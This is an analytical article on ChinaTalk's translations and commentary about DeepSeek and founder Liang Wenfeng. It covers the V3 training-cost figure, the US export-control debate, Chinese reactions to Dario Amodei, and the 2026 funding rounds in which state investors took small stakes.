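# ChinaTalk's coverage of DeepSeek and Beijing's response

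## ChinaTalk and its translations of Liang Wenfeng's interviews

ChinaTalk is an English-language newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology and policy. Jordan Schneider runs it and hosts the podcast. He has also been an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that works on defence and technology. Staff writers and guest authors write part of the newsletter, and some of the guests are anonymous. According to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, the staff writers in 2026 included Irene Zhang, Aqib Zakaria and Lily Ottinger.

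DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou. It trains large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and publishes the trained weights for anyone to download and run. Such models are usually called "open-source" even when the training data stays private. DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, on 20 January 2025 (Liu, 2025, *What is the DeepSeek effect*). A week later, Nvidia's share price fell by more than a tenth in a day, and reporters had very little to read about the views of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

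Yu Lili interviewed Liang Wenfeng twice for Waves (暗涌), a brand of the Chinese business news site 36Kr, in May 2023 and July 2024. Pekingnology's *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020*, written on the day of the Nvidia fall, describes the interviews as perhaps the only first-person accounts of the company and credits ChinaTalk with English versions of both. Another such account, leaked minutes of Liang's remarks to investors, appeared in 2026. ChinaTalk published its translations in late 2024, before the shock, and its archive page lists ten pieces on DeepSeek between 25 January and 14 February 2025. Culpium's *Deepseek is More Wall Street Than Silicon Valley* judged that nobody had done a better job of collecting and translating the material.

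### A hedge fund's laboratory, and two views of Beijing's role

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which trades on the output of computer models. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: The View from China*, a digest of Chinese coverage, Liang founded the fund in 2015. In a 2020 interview translated by Pekingnology, High-Flyer's chief executive, Lu Zhengzhe, said the trading began in 2008, when the founders were still students, and that the fund spent about 70% of its annual revenue on research and development. High-Flyer announced its move into large models in April 2023 and named the new organisation DeepSeek the following month.

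The fund's relations with the authorities in those years were poor, which suggests that Beijing was not grooming it as a favourite, whatever it did for DeepSeek later. Jiang, Cao and colleagues describe mounting regulatory pressure in 2022 in *How AI start-up DeepSeek upended industry assumptions and changed China's narrative*. That year, High-Flyer publicly denied that its trading had caused a plunge in Chinese shares. Early in 2024 the pressure spread across the industry. Pekingnology quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges froze the accounts of another quantitative fund, Ningbo Lingjun, for three days after it sold about $360 million of shares in under a minute. By then, High-Flyer's own funds were down by an average of 9.5% for the year.

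Beijing may have responded to DeepSeek's success by sponsoring the company with money, computing power and favorable policy. If so, state funds should appear among its shareholders, officials should steer scarce chips to it ahead of its rivals, and budgets or rules should change after January 2025 because of its success. Alternatively, Beijing may have only borrowed DeepSeek's prestige. In that case, leaders would praise the company, invite its founder to meetings and encourage officials to use its models, but keep to the spending and regulatory plans they had made before R1.

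Much of the visible evidence cannot show whether Beijing sponsored DeepSeek or took an interest only later, because it would praise DeepSeek and invite Liang to meetings in either case. The sources of DeepSeek's money and chips and the timing of policy can help distinguish the two. The interviews are useful here mainly as a baseline, since they record what DeepSeek had and lacked before anyone in Beijing had a reason to care about it.

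### The May 2023 interview

ChinaTalk published its translation of the earlier interview, *Deepseek: From Hedge Fund to Frontier Model Maker* (Ottinger, 2024), on 9 December 2024 as the second part of a series of translations about Chinese AI laboratories. The audio edition lasts 25 minutes, compared with 35 for the July 2024 interview. The Chinese originals differ in length by roughly the same proportion, which is consistent with ChinaTalk having translated all or nearly all of the earlier interview. Someone using the name Cosmia Nebula also translated both interviews into English, and the details below follow that translation of *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023).

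Liang described a gradual build-up from a single graphics card to 100 cards in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then about 10,000. Yu reports that High-Flyer spent around 200 million yuan on a first supercomputer with 1,100 processors, then 1 billion yuan on a second with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The whole second installation cost some 100,000 yuan per chip. High-Flyer made that investment in 2021, as SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* confirms, before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Yu cites a Chinese press count that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 such processors at the time of the interview. The others Yu mentions were large technology firms.

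Liang said that pure trading needed only a few cards and that High-Flyer wanted the rest out of curiosity about what AI could do. He said there was probably no commercial reason for DeepSeek, because basic research earns a poor return. High-Flyer would fund it from its research budget. He had also talked to other possible funders and found that venture capitalists wanted an early exit and a product to sell.

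In 2023 Liang was still looking for outside investors. Kevin Xu, an investor and newsletter writer whom Schneider interviewed in February 2025, said Liang had tried to raise venture capital and failed. This changes how the later interview reads, because by 2024 DeepSeek's lack of outside investors looked like a matter of principle.

Liang preferred ability to experience when hiring. Fresh graduates and people one or two years out of university filled most of the core technical posts at High-Flyer, and he meant to staff DeepSeek the same way. He argued that an experienced person will tell you at once how a thing should be done, while a novice has to keep working at it and may find a method that suits the current problem. He thought China had plenty of suitable candidates.

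### The July 2024 interview

By the time Yu interviewed Liang again, DeepSeek had started a price war. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race* translates this second interview and adds an introduction and notes. In May 2024 DeepSeek had released V2, a model priced at 1 yuan per million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Waves put that at about one-seventh of the cost of Meta's Llama 3 70B and one-seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Two design changes accounted for most of the saving. A new form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it, cut memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount. A "mixture of experts" design activated only part of the network for each token.

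Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, cut the price of an entry-level model five days later. Liang regarded ByteDance as the first real follower because it matched DeepSeek's price with its flagship model. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent then had to respond. He said he had not expected any of this; DeepSeek had set its price by adding a small margin to its costs.

Waves concluded that DeepSeek was profitable, but Liang's statement is only about the price DeepSeek charged customers for running the model. It doesn't show whether that income came close to covering the cost of the research.

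Liang said, "We will not change to closed source." He argued that secrecy gives only a brief advantage against a disruptive technology, so the lasting advantage is a team that keeps learning, and that publishing attracts talented engineers to it. He said nobody on the V2 team had returned from abroad and most members were new graduates, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, or people a few years into their careers.

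Yu then asked about fundraising, and Liang's reply bears most directly on Beijing's role. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said; the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. His claim about money has held up reasonably well. The Information reported in April 2026 that DeepSeek was in talks to raise outside capital for the first time, and that High-Flyer had financed it until then. By Liang's account, useful sponsorship in 2024 would have meant supplying chips rather than grants, and the American rules limited what any Chinese ministry could offer.

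Liang also put a number on the disadvantage under which Chinese laboratories worked. He estimated that the best of them needed twice the computing power of the best foreign ones to get the same result, because of weaker model structure and training dynamics (roughly, how efficiently a model learns as training proceeds). They might also need twice as much training data. The computation in a training run grows in proportion to the data, so the second handicap doubles the bill again:

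2 (structure and training) × 2 (data) = 4 times the computing power.

On these figures, 10,000 chips in China would be equivalent to 2,500 in a leading American laboratory, even if the chips were equally good. This is Liang's estimate, and he gave no measurements to support it in the interview. Multiplying the two handicaps also assumes that they are independent. The estimate does show why Liang treated research on architecture as a partial substitute for hardware he could not buy.

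The passage also allows a check of the translation, since three English versions exist. In ChinaTalk's version, Liang compares China's best capabilities with the best international levels. The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025) similarly compares China's best models with top global models. Cosmia Nebula's version uses "the best domestic or foreign level" as the standard, which makes little sense as an answer to a question about China's lag, so ChinaTalk's reading is better. ChinaTalk's wording is loose only at the end, where "four times more" computing power could suggest five times the original amount; the China Academy's "four times the resources" matches the arithmetic. All three versions agree in substance on the price war, the refusal to close the models, and chips mattering more than money.

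### Errors around the translation

The text that ChinaTalk's editors added is less reliable than the translation itself. The introduction opens by saying that DeepSeek's "latest R1 model" beat OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests, but R1 had not yet been released. The results came from R1-Lite-Preview, an earlier trial version, which the introduction names correctly three paragraphs later. The wrong name was already there before R1 became famous, since ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) repeated the claim about R1 on 31 December, three weeks before the release.

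ChinaTalk reports a "best guess" by Dylan Patel, the head of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek had access to upwards of 50,000 Hopper processors, Nvidia's generation after the A100. In the introduction, ChinaTalk calls this "orders of magnitude" more computing power than the 10,000 A100s the company admitted to having. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the phrase implies at least a hundredfold difference.

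Fifty thousand Hopper chips are five times as many as 10,000 A100s, but the ratio of their computing capacity depends on the type of Hopper chip. Nvidia rates the A100 at about 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and the H100, the standard Hopper chip, at about 990 trillion. Fifty thousand H100s would therefore have about 16 times the capacity of 10,000 A100s. The H20, a Hopper chip that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, is rated at about 148 trillion. If all 50,000 were H20s, the ratio would be about 2.4. A mix of Hopper chips would fall between these two ratios, far below 100.

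The count is disputed. Investors and researchers at a closed meeting in China on 26 January 2025 discussed the same figure, which the chief executive of the American firm Scale AI had already repeated in public. Geopolitechs' record of the meeting, *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, rejects it and gives about 10,000 A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s, bought before the ban. The H800, a Hopper variant that Nvidia made for China, matches the H100 in 16-bit speed, so that stock would have about twice the capacity of the A100s alone. ChinaTalk published its own translation of the meeting. Another English text, Cosmia Nebula's *A High Level Closed-Door Session Discussing DeepSeek* (2025), borrows heavily from ChinaTalk's and contains the same denial. The two sides agree only on the 10,000 A100s, and neither showed an inventory. Patel was guessing, and the people at the meeting were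 working from public information and had some interest in a story of Chinese thrift.

The remaining slips are small. Waves told Liang that people were calling DeepSeek the industry's catfish, and a translator's note in ChinaTalk suggests a reference to *Blossoms Shanghai*, a Wong Kar-wai television drama in which catfish stand for disruption because they eat their own kind. The more likely source is the "catfish effect", a stock phrase in Chinese business writing. In the fable behind it, a catfish keeps a tank of sardines alive by keeping them moving. Cosmia Nebula links the word to an article on the effect, and the China Academy writes "disruptor". The difference matters a little, because a catfish in the business sense helps its competitors. ChinaTalk's introduction also lists GPT-4 Turbo among "open weights rivals", although OpenAI never released the model's weights. ChinaTalk attributes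 one question near the end to "An Yong", which is the Chinese name of Waves in Latin letters. The China Academy presents An Yong as the interviewer throughout.

None of this affects Liang's answers. Readers can rely on ChinaTalk for what he said, but they should check the introduction's added claims against other sources before repeating them.

### The state in the interviews

Liang hardly mentions the Chinese government. He does not describe a subsidy, a state investor, a government contract or an official who helped or hindered him in either conversation. The only government action he presents as a constraint on DeepSeek is the American chip ban. This fits the rest of the record on DeepSeek's early funding, but his silence is weak evidence because Yu did not ask, and the owner of a hedge fund under regulatory pressure had good reason not to raise the subject in the press.

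Liang had much more to say about the nation, at least in the second interview. In *DeepSeek*, ChinaTalk's February 2025 podcast with Xu, Schneider noted a change of emphasis between the two interviews. To him, Liang sounded in 2023 like a man giving something to humanity with no thought of profit, and in 2024 like someone trying to show the world, and Chinese engineers themselves, that those engineers were capable of "hardcore innovation" (硬核创新).

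The change is real, though Schneider exaggerates Liang's 2023 position. Liang did hope then that even small applications could use large models cheaply, so that a few companies would not monopolise the technology, but the motive he gave repeatedly was curiosity. In its introduction to the 2024 interview, ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek's mission statement leaves out the stakes for humanity. Schneider's account of 2024 is better supported, since Liang says in that interview that China should become a contributor after decades of "freeriding" on Western technology, and that the real gap with the United States is one of originality versus imitation. This emphasis partly reflects Yu's questions, many of which were about why Chinese companies copy.

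*What does the man behind DeepSeek want?*, an essay by Wanning Sun published by the University of Technology Sydney, finds little sign in the interviews that Liang wanted to be the poster child for a nation-building project. Sun dates both interviews to 2023, and the description fits that year's interview better than the 2024 one. Even in 2024, Liang asked the state for nothing. He wanted Chinese society to change, and said attitudes would shift once people who did hard, original work could win fame and fortune by it. He thought this needed only time and some examples, and DeepSeek would soon be an example that the government could make famous.

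In January 2025, after describing the crackdown on quantitative funds, Pekingnology predicted that China hawks in the West and the Chinese government would both now say that Beijing had been cultivating High-Flyer and DeepSeek all along.

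## How ChinaTalk explained the January 2025 shock

DeepSeek released V3, the general-purpose model on which it built R1, on 26 December 2024. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, and American investors reacted a week later. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* called this the biggest one-day loss in US history. Fortune (2025) reported that shares in Broadcom, another chip designer, fell more than 19%, and that the US-listed shares of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, fell more than 15%. Charles Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, an article for Stanford University, noted that Nvidia gained about 9% the next day. That recovered a little under half of the loss.

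DeepSeek had published V3's training cost, which caused much of the alarm, a month before the market fell. On ChinaTalk's podcast of 1 February, Kevin Xu suggested that R1 attracted little notice until Stargate, a $500 billion American data-centre project, gave people something to compare it with. In *DeepSeek: What the Headlines Miss*, Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang interpreted R1's release around Donald Trump's inauguration as an attempt to shake American confidence, and likened it to a Huawei product launch during a visit by the US commerce secretary. Xu doubted this because a company seeking Western attention would be unlikely to release one model at Christmas and the next on inauguration day. He thought DeepSeek wanted to finish before the Lunar New Year holiday. Neither side had evidence of DeepSeek's reasons, but the quiet week after the release favours Xu's view.

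### The $5.6 million figure

ChinaTalk published its first two responses, a podcast on 25 January and Heim and Huang's guest essay the next day, before the market fell. Both addressed the idea that DeepSeek had made large numbers of chips unnecessary. That idea owed much to one figure, $5.576 million, which DeepSeek gave in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) as the cost of training V3. The calculation counts the hours for which each H800 chip was in use and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour:

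| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (teaching the model to answer as people want) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 of these chips, so the total equals about 57 days of work for the whole cluster. Several engineering choices kept the total that low. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, for any one token. The engineers did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which saves time and memory. They also had the chips exchange data while calculating, so little time was lost to waiting.

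The total covers only the final training run and, as DeepSeek says in the report, excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. Heim and Huang pointed out that it also omits staff, data and infrastructure. Nor does it include the cost of R1, or of the earlier reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training. High-Flyer's A100 cluster alone had cost roughly $150 million, more than 25 times the headline figure.

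DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million chip-hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million, using general formulas that relate a model's size and training data to its computing needs. The estimate isn't conclusive, because outsiders can verify the model's size but not how much text DeepSeek trained it on. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made this point in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, though he accepted the figure for the sake of argument.

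V3 was cheap even compared with other final training runs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.84 million chip-hours according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), 11 times as many as V3. Amodei said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. These comparisons suggest that V3 reduced training costs by roughly a factor of ten or less. The $5.6 million that investors compared with American companies' billions in data centre spending covered only one training run, while the billions were the budget of a whole business.

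Amodei went further and called V3's cost "on-trend" at best. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given quality falls about fourfold a year, and that V3 was behind the best American models of a year earlier by a factor of two in training cost:

4 (normal fall in cost over a year) × 2 (weaker performance) = 8 times cheaper.

By this reckoning, V3 beat the trend only if the American models cost more than about $45 million to train. That threshold depends heavily on the guess of a fourfold improvement each year. In 2020, Amodei's team published an estimate of 1.68-fold a year from better algorithms alone, which would lower the threshold to about $19 million. The true rate is probably higher than 1.68, since hardware improves too, but V3 may still have beaten the trend.

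### Why the controls had not failed

The 25 January podcast was a reply to commentators who thought R1 had shown export controls to be pointless. In *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage*, Schneider (2025) interviewed Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, where he led teams on policy and on preparing for AGI. Brundage accepted that a shortage of chips had pushed DeepSeek to economise. But he argued that if having fewer chips were an advantage, Washington could help American companies by taking theirs away. DeepSeek would prefer to have 100,000 or 200,000 more advanced chips, which it could use for experiments, longer training and many attempts at a hard problem.

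Schneider asked whether distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, might remove the need for all this hardware. Brundage replied that even if someone had already squeezed the best possible model into the smallest possible size, its owner would still want to run many copies at once, for the same reason that a country would rather have many Einsteins than one. In his view, the critics had overlooked that "imperfect is not the same as counterproductive," since the controls could still be slowing Chinese progress even though they had failed to stop it.

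Heim and Huang argued that it was too early to judge the American export controls. The first rules, in October 2022, restricted chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the result to China as the H800, which did DeepSeek's work about as well as a full-speed chip. Washington did not restrict the H800 until October 2023, so Chinese companies were still using data centres equipped before then. The real test of the controls would come when the companies had to replace or expand those data centres.

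They also expected the controls to affect the whole industry more than any single training run. AI companies typically spend 60–80% of their computing power on running models for customers, and a company short of chips can serve fewer people and generate less synthetic training data. Cheaper training doesn't remove this limit. It lets a small company reach a given level of ability, but a company with a far larger cluster can use the same techniques to build a better model.

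Defenders of the controls disagreed about why DeepSeek was so efficient. Brundage credited necessity. Heim and Huang thought the company had learned to manage with few chips because it first had many for trial and error. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek did not have far fewer resources than American laboratories, and that the controls were not the main cause of its innovations. V3's design gives Brundage some support. It overlaps calculation with communication, which compensates for the slow links that made the H800 legal to export, although this saves time on unrestricted chips too. If Amodei was right and the controls had barely affected DeepSeek by 2025, its success is not evidence either way about whether they worked.

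Heim and Huang also misapplied a number from the Waves interviews. They cited Liang as admitting a fourfold disadvantage in computing power, and Mok repeated the claim from ChinaTalk. Liang was estimating a gap in technique, which DeepSeek appeared to be closing with V3, so his number doesn't measure how many chips China had or lacked.

### An unusual company

DeepSeek overtook Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent even though they had more money and people. In *DeepSeek's Secret to Success*, a guest essay of 30 January, JS Tan, a doctoral candidate at MIT and former software engineer, sought to explain this by how the company treated its staff. He compared DeepSeek with the "996" routine (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week) common in Chinese technology firms. Many of those firms also set numerical targets, require weekly or daily reports and rank employees against one another. Tan argued that such methods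 suited the years when companies were competing to sign up users, but discourage people from trying ideas that may not work.

DeepSeek had about 150 employees and none of these controls. Researchers formed groups around particular problems and consulted whoever could help. Management gave more resources to promising ideas. A headhunter told Chinese media that the company wanted people with at most three to five years' experience and would turn down anyone with more than eight. Tan contrasted this with Zhipu, a state-backed developer that recruited senior people from Microsoft and Alibaba.

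Xu found Tan's account persuasive and added two conditions that made it possible. DeepSeek had funding from High-Flyer, so it was under no pressure to earn money. It had also run its own data centre since about 2019, as trading firms often do, so its engineers knew the hardware well and could test ideas immediately. Xu said a researcher at a larger company might wait two weeks for chips to test an idea.

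This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Much of what outsiders knew about DeepSeek's culture came from Liang, and Xu remarked that Liang used every interview partly to recruit. Tan and Xu also chose the company because it had succeeded, so their accounts can't separate the effect of its management from the effects of having 10,000 chips and a rich owner. They also disagreed about pay. Tan wrote that DeepSeek offered more than ByteDance, while Xu thought its larger rivals probably paid better.

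Xu warned ChinaTalk's listeners against drawing general lessons about China from a company as unusual as DeepSeek, or treating it as another product of industrial policy. He compared it with SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC was trying to reproduce something TSMC already knew how to do, so it could hire an experienced TSMC engineer, build a team around him and apply state subsidies. At the frontier of AI, nobody knows the next step and experience of the last one helps much less, so a government that copied SMIC's method would fund the wrong people.

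Tan reached a similar conclusion, calling DeepSeek an outlier whose conditions the mainstream Chinese system was unlikely to reproduce. But in the same essay Tan also called the company a turning point after which China was competing with the West on equal terms, which is more than an outlier can show about a country. Later events have weakened the stronger claim that China needed more companies organised like DeepSeek. In mid-2026, on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, Schneider counted some 15 to 20 Chinese companies building models, including the food-delivery company Meituan. Several were competitive, and they were not all small laboratories free of commercial pressure.

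### Reception in China

The Chinese investment firm Shixiang (拾象) hosted the closed meeting of 26 January at which participants rejected the 50,000-chip estimate. The notes that ChinaTalk translated compare progress in AI to a staircase. The company that finds the next step must pay for many failed experiments, while those behind it already know where to aim and need about a tenth of the computing power. On this view, R1 was cheap partly because OpenAI had shown with o1 that reasoning models worked, and its price was a poor guide to the cost of the next discovery.

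The participants expected demand for chips to stay strong and thought DeepSeek might do better with 100,000 or 200,000 of them. They estimated that China was three to nine months behind, while outsiders had assumed two years. ChinaTalk highlighted the point about chips, which matched what its own guests had been saying. But the notes record remarks by several unnamed people, and not all of them emphasized chips. According to one remark, the episode was about Americans discovering how capable and efficient Chinese engineers were, rather than about computing power.

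Outside the industry, many people discussed DeepSeek in terms of *guoyun* (国运), or national destiny, an old term that links the fortunes of the state to the movements of the heavens. Feng Ji, whose studio made the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, started this by calling DeepSeek a *guoyun*-level achievement. *DeepSeek and Destiny*, Afra's guest essay for ChinaTalk, described what followed over the New Year holiday. Social media users asked the chatbot to tell their fortunes, and feng shui masters went to study Liang's ancestral home. A modest reply to Feng, attributed to Liang, spread widely before readers learned it was fake.

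Afra, a freelance writer and podcaster, interpreted the mood as a response to the pandemic and to the old charge that China only copies. After the pandemic, people wanted a story in which their hardships led to something good, and each technical success seems to refute the charge of copying. Xi Jinping had linked reform and scientific innovation to *guoyun* in a 2018 speech, so officials could draw on the idea long before DeepSeek gave it a popular example.

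Afra drew on social media, the press and personal experience. A reader living in China objected in the comments that the new optimism might not extend beyond technology circles. The reader had seen little of it in daily life, but admitted to seeing only a small part of the country. The reader also pointed to an interview with the historian Xu Jilin, who thinks young Chinese people care more about everyday concerns than grand theories. Neither Afra nor the reader had survey data. The essay is good evidence that optimistic talk was common online, but it can't show how many people felt that way.

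### Amodei and his Chinese critics

ChinaTalk published its interview with Amodei on 5 February. He wanted tighter export controls, especially a ban on the H20, a chip Nvidia could still sell to China. The H20 is poor for training models but good for running them, and reasoning models take a lot of computing power to run.

His argument began with safety. If the United States and China are evenly matched, neither can slow down to make its systems safe without falling behind. American companies are all subject to the same law, but no authority stands above the two governments, and he thought a treaty unlikely without much stronger evidence of danger. With a two-year lead, American developers might spend six months on safety and still be ahead. He thought two years was the most they could hope for and admitted that the plan might be futile.

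Amodei saw chips as the way to get that lead. He expected that AI better than nearly all humans at nearly everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers might be able to hide 50,000 Hopper chips, the number DeepSeek reportedly had, which he valued at about $1 billion. At the same price, a million chips would cost $20 billion, and he doubted that anyone could hide purchases that large.

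Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and would benefit if DeepSeek could not get chips. Amodei said in his essay that he was leaving aside whether DeepSeek threatened American companies, but he told ChinaTalk that Anthropic's main competitors were whoever released strong models, open or not. This conflict of interest is a good reason to check his estimates, especially the claim that V3 was merely on trend, but it does not refute his argument, which Brundage, Heim and Huang largely shared. Nvidia had the opposite interest, and Brundage had warned that it would use DeepSeek to lobby for looser rules.

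A Chinese engineer had already answered Amodei's essay in a viral post, which ChinaTalk quoted on 31 January without naming the engineer. The engineer argued that AI was spreading irreversibly across the world, so the United States would not monopolise it and China would not be contained. Export controls, the engineer wrote, might change the pace of this spread but could not stop it.

That concedes most of what Amodei needed, since his safety argument requires only a delay. Their main disagreement is over what happens afterwards. Amodei thought a temporary lead might become permanent, because AI systems could help build better ones. The engineer assumed that other countries would catch up anyway, but gave no reason in the passage ChinaTalk quoted why they would do so fast enough to prevent that.

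Reactions to the interview itself were harsher. ChinaTalk collected comments from WeChat and Weibo in *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek*, published on 14 February. One writer accused Amodei of using safety as a shield for technological hegemony. Others saw a double standard in his criticising DeepSeek's safety while hoping its engineers would come to work in America. Several described the controls as a way to buy time, which fairly summarised what he had said. He had also told Schneider that he objected to authoritarian government, not to Chinese people. One WeChat translation containing that passage disappeared, but other translations and a video on Bilibili stayed up.

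### Computing power in 2026

On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Schneider still thought that computing power would matter most in the long run. ChinaTalk estimated that the rest of the world had 10 to 12 times as much as China, counting both chips and cloud access. He expected the ratio to stay between 10 and 13 for another five years, because analysts can count the factories and machines that will make the chips. But he thought the best Chinese models were only five or six months behind the best American ones, down from nine to twelve months shortly before.

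So the shortage has not kept Chinese companies far from the frontier, and the two-year lead Amodei wanted does not exist. It does more to limit how widely they can run their models, because serving a model to millions of people takes far more computing power than training it. Of the forecasts ChinaTalk published in January 2025, Heim and Huang's prediction that controls can do more to a whole industry than to any one training run has held up best.

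The estimate is ChinaTalk's own, and American policy could change the ratio. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a guest condemned Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, which Amodei had wanted to ban. Large H200 sales would narrow the gap even if China built no new factories.

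## Whether the state made DeepSeek a national champion

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang Wenfeng attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang. Li had invited academics and business people from many fields to comment on the government's draft annual work report. Officials must have chosen Liang before the American reaction to R1, so someone in government already thought DeepSeek worth hearing from. On 17 February, Xi Jinping met private business leaders in Beijing, including Liang and the founders of Huawei and Tencent. Liang was one of many guests at both meetings, and there is no sign that either brought his company money or chips.

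On 6 February, between the two meetings, ChinaTalk published *Dario Amodei + DeepSeek's New Burdens*, in which the anonymous contributor Code Smith considered where such attention might lead. Code Smith took the Li Qiang meeting as a clear sign that the government had noticed DeepSeek, but called the evidence of state involvement "flimsy". The essay told readers to watch for four things: golden shares or a state representative on the board, direct state funding, preferential access to computing power or data, and major government contracts. By December 2026 DeepSeek had clearly received state funding, but the evidence for the other three is weak.

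### What state support might bring and cost

Code Smith thought DeepSeek might draw on a new 60-billion-yuan state fund for AI, or on a Bank of China programme worth 1 trillion yuan. Political backing would also reassure private investors. Local governments run much of China's computing capacity and could give DeepSeek priority, and ministries could give it access to their health, traffic or industrial data. Officials might even help it get around the American chip controls. Hikvision, an image-recognition company, had already grown rich by selling to the state.

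In return, Liang could expect questions about his loyalty to the Party and about conduct at High-Flyer. Officials might take up researchers' time with political study sessions or push them towards the state's priorities. With a golden share, officials might stop DeepSeek from publishing its best models. Closer ties to Beijing would also make foreign bans and sanctions more likely.

The remaining danger was complacency, which Code Smith illustrated with two older companies. Lenovo won a large national tender in 1996, and direct state purchases rose from 21% to 31% of its sales. Douglas Fuller, whose book *Paper Tigers, Hidden Dragons* is the source for this account, argues that Lenovo lost its reason to innovate because the state would keep buying. Huawei also gained from official favour after its founder, Ren Zhengfei, met President Jiang Zemin in 1994. But Ren declined an offer of more state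 loans, and the company committed at least 10% of its revenue to research. In 2002 it made its first loss after spending 6 billion yuan on a mobile standard whose launch the Chinese government kept delaying.

Huawei had to sell that equipment abroad because the state had not given it a market at home. The episode is therefore partly a case of the state withholding support, which makes the contrast less clear. Still, the comparison is a reason to check DeepSeek's accounts for how much of its income comes from the state.

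Code Smith also considered whether DeepSeek might turn to a hyperscaler, as OpenAI had to Microsoft when it ran short of computing power. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei were probably all offering partnerships. On ChinaTalk's podcast that month, Schneider and Xu also thought such companies could help DeepSeek more than the state could. Code Smith worried that a partner would want influence in return, since the Microsoft deal had helped turn OpenAI into a for-profit company with closed models.

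### The 2026 funding rounds

The Information reported that alarm at Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, led DeepSeek to seek outside money in 2026, which suggests that the initiative came from Liang rather than Beijing. In May, before the round closed, *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) said that DeepSeek had just taken its first outside investment, from the Chinese government. Others expected the "Big Fund", the state's main investor in semiconductors, to lead the round.

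The state did not make DeepSeek a national champion. When the company's funding round closed in June, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the largest backer was Liang himself, who put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan.

The National AI Industry Investment Fund, apparently the 60-billion-yuan fund that Code Smith had mentioned, did take part, and on better terms than anyone else. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, a Reuters story based on The Information's reporting, describes the terms. Other investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, gave up their voting rights and agreed not to sell for five years. The state fund bought its shares in DeepSeek directly, kept its voting rights and was exempt from the ban on selling.

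Reuters could not verify this at the time, but the company registry later confirmed the fund's direct holding. According to Ao Jin's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (2026), a report for the STAR Market Daily, the July records showed that the fund held about 0.28% of DeepSeek and the partnership 8.52%.

The registry also helps settle what the company was worth. Jiang's source put it at about 400 billion yuan after the investment. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) gives a figure of more than 350 billion, from a filing by a luggage manufacturer that had invested indirectly. The state fund paid 1 billion yuan for its 0.28%, so:

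1 billion yuan ÷ 0.0028 ≈ 357 billion yuan.

At that price, the partnership's 8.52% stake cost about 30 billion yuan. Subtracting that and the state fund's 1 billion from the 50 billion leaves about 19 billion for Liang, close to the sum Jiang reported.

State investors played a much larger part in the second round, which DeepSeek completed in the autumn. Zhidongxi's (智东西) *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese digest of The Information's reporting, is the source for the price of 1 billion yuan and for the state's shares of the money in the table below. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* is the source for the later valuation. Except for the 0.28%, the figures in the last two rows can be calculated from the other rows.

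| | First round (June 2026) | Second round (autumn 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | about 50 billion yuan | about 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | about 357 billion yuan | about 615.5 billion yuan |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | about 27% |
| State investors' money | 1 billion yuan | about 28.5 billion yuan |
| Part of DeepSeek this bought | 0.28% | about 4.6% |

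China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and the state-backed financial firms CICC and Citic Securities each invested between 2 and 8 billion yuan. The AI fund added another billion. After the dilution of the fund's first holding, state investors together now own just under 5% of DeepSeek.

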